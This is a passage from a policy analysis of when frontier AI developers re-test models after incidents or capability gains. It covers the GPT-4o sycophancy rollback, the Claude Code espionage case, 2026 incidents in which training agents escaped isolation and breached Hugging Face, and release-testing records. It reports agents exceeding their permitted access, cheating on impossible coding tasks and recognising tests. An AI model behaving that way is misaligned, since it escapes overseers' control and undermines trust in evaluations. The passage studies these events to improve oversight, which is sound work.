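Five steps lead from an event to a response. Someone must detect the event, staff must judge how serious it is (triage), and someone must decide whether the earlier argument still holds. If it may not, testers examine the model again, and the developer acts on what they find. The table compares these steps in OpenAI's framework for its legal duties and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework.

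| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press | Monitoring after release, including information about incidents |
| Triage | An internal incident plan covers severity and whom to notify | General escalation procedures |
| Judging the earlier argument | Reasonable grounds to believe it no longer holds | Staff may update the risk assessment or safety case |
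| Re-testing | A new risk assessment before a report update; optional light tests | Left to the company's judgement |
| Action | Containment, fixes and any reports the law requires | Governance review of material changes to a safety case |

OpenAI's process is the more complete of the two. For models under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can give the company grounds to carry out a new risk assessment and then update its report on the model. So can a change in how people use the model, or in how OpenAI connects it to its other systems. But the incident investigation only has to establish the cause, scope and impact. If the cause is a wrongly configured server, staff can fix it and close the case without checking whether the model did something the last assessment had ruled out.

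Google DeepMind can reopen a safety case in response to monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the company has them only for models that have reached one of its listed capability levels. If a model below all of those levels proved to be very good at an unlisted kind of fraud, staff would have to rely on the company's general promise to learn from monitoring, or on a review of the framework itself.

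Google DeepMind also considers how often related incidents have happened when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. A low number of incidents can justify weaker safeguards. This is reasonable if the company detects most incidents, but a low number may mean its monitoring is poor.

The two provisions for unscheduled risk analyses in Anthropic's policy, described earlier, both start from a judgement about a model's capabilities. An incident could inform that judgement, but neither provision makes an incident a trigger.

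An event trigger has an obvious drawback, which is that the event comes first. Suppose the developer detects each dangerous use of a model with probability p, dangerous uses happen r times a day, and the developer takes T days to act after the first detection. On average, the number of dangerous uses before it acts is

N = 1/p + r × T

If a dangerous use occurs every two days, and the developer detects 20% of such uses and takes ten days to respond, N is 5 + 5, or 10. Doubling the detection rate to 40% reduces N to 7.5, and so does halving the response time. Even perfect detection and an instant response leave one dangerous use, which would be unacceptable if it involved a biological weapon.

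### What the law requires after an incident

Three sets of rules give deadlines for reporting incidents. Only the European one connects an incident to a new assessment.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | New assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, if the incident materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks |
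| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so a company with weak monitoring can meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

California's SB 53 can indirectly make a developer's firm promise to re-test after an incident enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. OpenAI uses its framework to meet this requirement, but the state has little to enforce on re-testing because the company's light tests are optional.

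The legal definitions also depend heavily on harm. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These limits are sensible for deciding when to involve a government but much too high for triggering new tests, because a harmless event can also reveal a new ability. If an agent breaks into a test server that holds nothing of value, the developer learns as much about the agent's skill as it would from a break-in at a bank.

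### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. No major framework listed this tendency, called sycophancy, as a hazard.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, complaints and internal evidence had led it to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was fast partly because millions of people used the model and many of them noticed the change in ordinary conversations. An ability that only a few users knew how to bring out would not have drawn so many complaints.

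Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, although standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. The company went ahead and later called this the wrong decision. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI had worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries before GPT-4o's original launch, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, but that was almost a year before the update and could not have revealed a flaw that the update introduced.

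Afterwards, OpenAI re-examined its release process more than the model. It planned to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores looked good. The new tests will help with the next sycophantic update but not with a different kind of surprise. Letting concerns block a release is more useful here because it gives more weight to a tester's unexplained doubts.

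### Anthropic's espionage report

In Anthropic's case from later that year, outsiders deliberately misused its model for cyberattacks, a listed concern. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and warned the organisations affected. It published its findings on 13 November.

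Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It also found that the model sometimes overstated its results, so the attackers had to check them. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details to verify its account.

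The company responded by improving its detection methods and the classifiers that flag malicious use. It did not announce a new full assessment of the model. Whether it should have carried one out depends on what the attack revealed, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The model was more capable than the last assessment had found.
- The assessment was right about the model, but the safeguards failed to stop people from using a known ability.
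- The attackers supplied much of the skill themselves, through their tools and the way they divided up the work.

A developer can partly separate these explanations by repeating the task in a safe copy of the setting. If the model succeeds there with ordinary tools, the earlier assessment underestimated it. If it succeeds only with the attackers' tools, the assessment didn't do enough to elicit the model's abilities, and other models that went through the same tests may need re-testing. If the last assessment had already recorded the ability, the developer should re-test the model's safeguards. But investigators often can't reconstruct the attackers' tools completely, so the answer may remain uncertain.

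### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved models acting without instructions, often before release. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July, agents with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concludes from this and similar cases that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards.

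The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, detected it and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. Any system of event triggers has a serious flaw if the developer monitors only the models it considers highly capable, because underestimating a model then also removes the most likely way to discover the mistake.

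By 18 August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning that was preparing models for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its Sol model, which adds about 20% in computation. Using capability to decide which models to monitor could repeat the original mistake, but a lower cut-off leaves more room for error.

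The company also replayed a record of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful test of a safeguard, but the designers already knew about the incident, so the result may overstate how well the system would detect something new.

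On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet without permission. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

News coverage gave different reasons for this second pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, while IT之家's summary of OpenAI's later account linked it to the incident on 20 September. Both may have contributed. Without a published rule on what triggers a pause, outsiders can only infer the reason from the order of events.

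A pause prevents further harm and gives staff time, but the developer still has to re-test the model to find out what it can do. OpenAI's published changes concern isolation, monitoring and evidence about alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) more than new measurements of capability. These changes fit the immediate problem, since the agents had gone beyond their instructions. But Pachocki's explanation implies that the capability estimate had also been wrong, and better monitoring doesn't correct the method that produced that estimate.

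### Reviews at other developers

An incident at one company is a reason for others to check their own models, because those models often have similar abilities and undergo similar tests. The Hugging Face breach set off what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls a wave of similar admissions. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

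The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. The timing suggests that the July breach led companies to check their own records more carefully, or made them more willing to publish what they already knew. The second would be more worrying, because it would mean that developers had withheld evidence their competitors could have used as a reason to test again.

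The published rules barely provide for testing a model again after an incident elsewhere. OpenAI's legal framework lists incidents elsewhere in the industry as one factor in deciding when to review the framework, but that review covers the company's procedures, not the capabilities of a particular model. A simple rule would have a developer ask, within a week of a serious incident elsewhere, whether its own models could have done the same thing, and test them if it doesn't know.

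### OpenAI's rewrite of its rules

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to a test result indicating that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, one of the framework's listed hazards. Together they led the company to question the framework itself, a larger step than re-testing one model.

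On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose unintended behavior by its models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

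Under such a rule, a developer would need a current argument, supported by evidence, for continuing the run, and an incident that contradicted the argument would remove the permission to continue. The developer therefore wouldn't need a separate trigger for each kind of event. Staff who wanted to continue would have to show why it was safe, whereas under most event triggers someone who is worried has to show why the developer should stop. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

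*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, brought many of these changes together. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI no longer relies only on isolated test environments and has cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet. Staff can now stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this will delay some releases.

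These measures shorten the response time in the formula above and make some incidents less likely. They do not replace the Preparedness Framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was still using the old framework's levels in early November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The announced rewrite may keep those levels.

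### Which incidents become public

OpenAI's reporting framework lets any employee flag a possible incident. Investigators work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then place the case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. There is no deadline for complex cases, which are the most likely to require re-testing because they may lead to a broader safety review.

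The first six reports show how long the process used to take. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the problems.

| Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication on 16 September |
|---|---|
| 25 May | 114 |
| 9 July | 69 |
| 9 August | 38 |

Detection could take even longer. In one of the cases discovered on 25 May, a model posted a file online so that it could cite the file. This closely matches a case that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If they are the same case, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it.

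The published cases are also a selection. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's warning that they were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. The company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In one case, Reuters reported that officials had known about unauthorised activity by agents on a disused German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

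That may justify not publishing another report, but it would be a poor reason not to test again. If a model repeats behaviour that the developer has already investigated, the earlier fix may have failed, or the behaviour may be more common than anyone thought. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The figure shows how far two parties can differ when they have no agreed definition, but not what share of incidents OpenAI left out, since it is an allegation and the state may count incidents differently from the company.

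OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry lacks a common standard for such disclosures and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Dario Amodei went further on 30 November by proposing a federal law requiring companies to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He announced the same day that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and said that no incident had caused the delay. A developer that can find reasons to stop before anything goes wrong is less dependent on events to trigger re-examination.

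### Findings from outside researchers and governments

Outside researchers can sometimes provide evidence that a model needs retesting before anyone is harmed. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. The finding worked as a trigger because it was specific, the developer could reproduce it, and it reached people who could act on it.

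Outsiders can also check a developer's account of an incident. METR published its own brief investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Outside investigators can find causes the developer overlooked, but they depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI expects them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", but each has a set subject, and none of the four subjects is a general search for new capabilities. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

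In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Under the terms he described for Apollo Research, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

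These terms allow readers to see where evidence is missing, which OpenAI's own incident reports do not. The assessment also has a clear baseline, because Apollo Research will examine four specific claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
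- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could serve as the baseline for an event trigger. A single confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim, and OpenAI would have to re-examine any safety argument that relied on it.

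## How the rules were applied in model releases from 2023 to 2026

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes test results in a model card or system card, and sometimes explains whether its policy required the tests. Anthropic has described its triggers in more detail than OpenAI or Google, so its releases make up most of the record.

### Claude 3 Opus and the first full round of tests

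Anthropic first ran its original policy's whole procedure on Claude 3 Opus, which it released in March 2024. According to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff applied the 4x rule to both finished models and models still in training, and re-tested the most capable model every three months.

In Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the section on catastrophic risks covers the results but not the trigger. Readers can't tell from it which condition Claude 3 Opus had met, or how far it was ahead of the last tested model. Staff used a version of the model that refused fewer requests and ran several rounds of tests, some of them on earlier versions from training. Each hazard had its own warning level:

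- For autonomy, the model had to pass at least half of five tasks, succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. One task was to write a simple program that spreads itself between unprotected computers. The model failed at least three of the five.
- For biology, one warning sign was that non-experts with the model answered dangerous questions over 25% more accurately than non-experts with Google. Another was a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets. Neither happened.
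- For cybersecurity, the model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six classes of expert task, and security researchers had to find its work impressive. It scored 30% on one task, but only with substantial hints.

One hazard test included a comparison trigger: a large gain over Claude 2.1 would have led experts to read the transcripts, even if the absolute score was modest. But Claude 3 Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic suspected that its testing had not brought out the model's full ability, which would also have hidden part of any gain.

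In a memory test, staff hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents about programming and start-ups. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it to check whether it was paying attention, a response staff had not set out to test for. Anthropic mentioned this as a possible limitation of such artificial tests. By August 2025, its routine audits measured how often a model showed signs of recognising a test.

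### Two updates below the 4x threshold

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and said the model did not reach the 4x threshold for the full procedure. The company still tested its capabilities in weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. It said it did so because it was still learning how often to test and had voluntarily committed to targeted testing before major releases. The UK government's AI safety institute tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial study of the model's autonomy.

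The document's safety section covers only the compute condition, although about three months had passed since Claude 3 Opus was released. It gives no estimate of effective compute, so readers can't tell whether the increase was, for example, 1.5x or 3.9x.

In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It said neither had triggered the full procedure. The table shows how much the models had improved on two programming tests since Claude 3 Opus.

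| Model | Anthropic's own coding test | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 78% | 49.0% |

The upgraded model solved more than twice as many problems as Claude 3 Opus on both tests. Scores on whole tasks can rise quickly when the underlying improvement is moderate, so this doesn't prove that the model had passed the 4x threshold. But it shows how much practical ability a company can add without setting off its trigger.

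Anthropic named no baseline for the October models, so readers can't tell whether smaller gains had added up since Claude 3 Opus. Its routine re-tests may have moved the baseline in the meantime. Anthropic also said that it had carried out "comprehensive safety evaluations" under its policy, but that the models had not triggered the full evaluation protocol. If the October tests counted as a full assessment, they would have reset the baseline for the next model; otherwise, that model should have been compared with an earlier baseline.

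The upgraded Sonnet could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. It completed 14.9% of a set of everyday computer tasks when limited to 15 steps and 22% when limited to 50, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic checked whether this ability changed its analysis of the listed hazards and decided that it did not. It reasoned that anyone who needed a model to click through a program for them would probably lack the other knowledge required for an extreme cyberattack.

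That check happened because someone recognised a new kind of ability. The 4x rule had not been triggered. The check covered only whether the ability made the listed hazards worse. A separate team searched for other abuses and identified mass account creation, mass content distribution, bypassing age checks and abusive form filling. The team considered none of them imminent.

### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in October 2024

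A week before the upgraded Sonnet came out, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. One was the three-day delay to its evaluations. Its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. The new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months and clarified how to count it, which the old policy had left ambiguous.

The other three concerned the tests themselves:

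- Staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that they considered better, without first updating the policy. The old wording left it unclear whether they had to.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the 6x safety buffer. They relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

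Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and that it probably hadn't substantially underestimated its models. The missing elicitation still looks more serious than the delay. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks. If the same were true of the affected tests, leaving it out would cause a larger error than the 4x change the trigger was meant to catch. The effect on Anthropic's tests may have been much smaller, but the company didn't say which tests were affected or by how much.

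Outsiders had no practical way to find any of these problems. Even to detect the delay, they would have needed to know when the interval started and when staff finished their work. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a breach of only three days. But the disclosure also shows that tests can almost meet a deadline and still fall short in other ways.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after a full assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains the release decision by citing the policy's requirement for comprehensive evaluations before the release of frontier models. The explanation doesn't mention the 4x or six-month conditions, but this makes little difference for a major new model, because the tests took place whichever condition applied.

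Staff tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training. Different versions did best in different areas, so the report to the company's leaders included every version's scores. Testing several versions is a sensible precaution when a trigger has fired, since the final version may not be the best at every dangerous task. A second internal team then criticised the first team's findings.

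The most informative test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, with the same margin, which is about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

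The result was therefore within the acceptable range, but the groups were small. If both averages were off by the full margin of error in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

Other tests gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a screening step that relied on those questions would have shown no improvement. However, the factor in the planning trial had been only 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, and some automated virology tasks showed a clear improvement. Several outside experts who probed Opus 4 also said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested.

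### Claude Opus 4.1, tested although the rule did not require it

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, is the clearest published example of a model that stayed below a numerical trigger. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) quoted both conditions and stated that the model met neither relative to Claude Opus 4. New evaluations were therefore "not required", but Anthropic ran some voluntarily.

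| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speed-up of a program for AI chips | 72.7x | 58.5x |
| Training a model to play a text-based game, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 |

These results support the description of the model as an incremental update, since the gains are small and several scores fell. But they don't show how much effective compute increased, and Anthropic published no figure. The time condition is easier to check, because the two releases were only about three months apart.

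The rule affected how deeply Anthropic tested its models. It ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 4.1, with no trials involving people and no probing by outside experts. It also skipped one of its two sets of AI research tasks and the survey of employees who used the model. No government partner tested the model before release. In 2024, Anthropic had brought in the UK institute and METR for both Sonnet releases, even though those hadn't triggered the full procedure either. A company can scale back voluntary tests from one release to the next without breaking any promise, and doing so seems reasonable for an update as small as Opus 4.1.

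Anthropic ran a lighter follow-up to look for large, unexpected shifts in Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour. An automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of Opus 4.1 and its predecessor. The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. The follow-up was close to a surprise-based trigger with the previous model as the baseline, but Anthropic did not say how large a shift would have led to more tests.

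Retesting the old model also uncovered mistakes in the baseline. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible programming tasks when told not to. The correct figure was 19%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so anyone comparing it with the original figure would have thought cheating had more than tripled, when it had hardly changed. An error in the other direction could hide a real increase. A developer that relies on old scores should therefore re-run at least some of the old model's tests and keep the original scores on record.

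### OpenAI's releases

While OpenAI's 2x rule was in force, until April 2025, the company's published findings described how dangerous a model was in each category. For example, METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Such findings don't show whether staff had tested at each doubling of effective compute. To check that, an outsider would need a list of checkpoints with each one's effective compute and test date.

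OpenAI also tested products built on existing models. Deep research, a 2025 tool that searches the web and writes long reports, used a version of o3. OpenAI found that versions without safeguards were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That July, it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. In both cases, the company treated extra training and new tools as reasons to assess safety again.

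OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The company's new framework, published the next day, also treats frontier models more strictly than lesser updates.

OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since the company already had stronger reasoning models. But companies normally show that a model is behind the frontier by publishing results, and OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-4.1 in a system card at release. In effect, the decision to call the model "not frontier" was the screening step. Anthropic made a similar judgement about Claude Opus 4.1 and published 22 pages of evidence with it.

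GPT-5, released in August 2025, needed tests under the new framework simply because it was a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, says OpenAI released the model with the safeguards for its High level in biology and chemistry.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it didn't publish the card at launch because the first version was experimental. But people outside the company could already use the model, and they had no safety results for it until the card came out. A developer can delay safety results for every new version in the same way by calling each one experimental.

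By then, Google DeepMind had replaced its 6x rule with a promise of regular tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels but did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The safety buffer worked as it should, since a warning below the dangerous level led Google to test more often and prepare earlier. But the alert came from a test for a listed hazard, so it offers little evidence of how the company would respond to a general gain in capability. Outsiders also can't verify "more often" without knowing how often Google tested before and after the alert.

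The same comparison found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may test their models internally, but they have made no public promise about when to do so.

### Judgements about the frontier in 2026

Anthropic had promised to publish sabotage risk reports for models that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, and on 10 February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. This was a public case of a comparison with an earlier model triggering a report. The report analyzed the risk even though Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research.

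Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that had contained the 4x rule. It explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but that passing them didn't show the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

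This weakens any screening step that depends on quick tests. Even when a trigger correctly prompts a closer review, the review may not produce an answer before the next release.

Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly asks whether a model is more capable than any it has already analysed. It decided that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. It evaluated the model under the policy and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low given its existing safeguards, but did not produce a new Risk Report.

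*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reasoning works only if the new model is no more capable than the old one in any relevant respect. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, one on evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders and the other on predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences. Anthropic gave these results little weight.

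The objection is logically sound, but two better scores are not strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 was more dangerous in this area, because a slightly weaker model will often score higher on a few tests by chance when there are many. Repeating the two tests with more attempts would take little effort and help settle the question.

The critique also points out that Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, after assessing Mythos Preview. An earlier model's result can apply to a later model only if both are held to the same threshold, or if someone checks the old evidence against the new threshold.

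A model released to the public can pose more risk than an equally capable model that only selected partners can use, because more people can misuse it. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.8 therefore depended on its safeguards as well as on the comparison with a restricted model.

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described it as substantially stronger "across the board" than its direct predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's best publicly available model.

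The second baseline is better for deciding whether the public has gained a new ability, but less useful for finding out whether something unexpected happened in training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5, another of the company's strongest models, on some automated chemical and biological tests. Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in that area, and concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the higher weapons threshold.

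Anthropic also says it may skip expensive investigations, such as trials with people, when a model does not push the frontier, because it considers these investigations unlikely to change the result. This saves effort, but it makes the initial judgement of whether a model pushes the frontier more important. For Claude Opus 4, the trial with people was one of the main reasons for caution. If cheaper tests wrongly suggest that a model is behind the frontier, Anthropic may skip the trial that would have shown the mistake.

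### What outsiders can check

The table brings the cases together. "Fired" refers to what the developer reported.

| Release | General rule in force | Fired? | Tests | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 4x or three months | Full tests, condition not named | Biology, cyber, autonomy | Results by hazard |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 4x or three months | No, below 4x | Weapons, cyber, autonomy; outside testers | Summary of findings |
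| Routine re-test, 2024 | Three months | Yes, by date | Some lacked basic elicitation | Notice that it was three days late |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4x or six months | No | Weapons, cyber, autonomy; outside testers | Summary of findings |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4x or six months | Full tests, condition not named | Automated tests, trials with people, outside experts | Detailed results |
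| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 4x or six months | No, neither condition | Automated tests only | Scores beside those of Claude Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Clearly exceeds Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Analysis of sabotage risk | Sabotage risk report |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Significantly more capable than earlier models | No | Weapons, AI research, misalignment, cyber | System card, no new Risk Report |
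| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Significantly more capable than models already analysed | No | Mostly in-house, some outside testing | System card |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 2x | Finding given as a level | Included biology | "Medium" level |
| Deep research, 2025 | 2x | Finding given as a level | Included biology | Close to helping novices |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 2x | Called not a frontier model | No results in a system card | No system card |
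| GPT-5, August 2025 | Every new frontier model | Yes, by its release | Included biology and chemistry | Safeguards for High level |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Regular tests, with alert thresholds | Cyber alert reached | Listed hazards | Model card about three weeks after release |

Anthropic reported that a trigger had fired in two of its nine cases, the routine re-test and Claude Opus 4.6. In five others it said the model had stayed below the threshold, and in the remaining two it ran a full assessment without naming the condition that led to it. The table covers only a selection of releases, so these counts don't show how often triggers fire in general.

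Anthropic tested all five models that stayed below the line, so the trigger had no visible effect on whether testing took place. It did affect how much work the tests involved and whether the company was required to do that work.

Published figures about the triggers are rare. Anthropic gave no measured increase in effective compute for any of the five releases made under the 4x rule, though it said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 were below 4x. The most exact figure on record is the three-day delay, which outsiders know about only because the company admitted it.

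Anyone can check a claim about timing by comparing release dates, so a model released three months after the last assessed one is unlikely to have broken a six-month rule. Researchers can check a claim about relative capability by running public benchmarks, if both models are on sale. For example, they could test whether Claude Opus 5 is no more capable than Claude Fable 5, at least on tasks that the models' safeguards allow. Few researchers could compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview this way, because only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview.

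Readers cannot independently check a developer's effective compute figures, its results from testing versions without safeguards, or its results on tests whose questions it keeps secret for good reason. Outside testers such as the UK institute can provide some independent evidence, but they usually examine what a model can do. None of the releases described here came with an outside check of the developer's decision about whether a trigger had been met.

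A developer could make that decision much easier to check by stating in each system card the baseline model, the date of its last full assessment, the measured change with a margin of error, and the limit that would have led to more tests. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic published the baseline and the limits but not the measured change in effective compute, which it could have given as a range without revealing how much it had spent on training.

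## How well general triggers catch capabilities outside the listed hazards

Although a general trigger isn't tied to a specific hazard, the tests that follow it usually are. A developer may notice that a model has become much more capable, spend a month examining it, and still miss a new danger because every test concerns weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

### General triggers, specific tests

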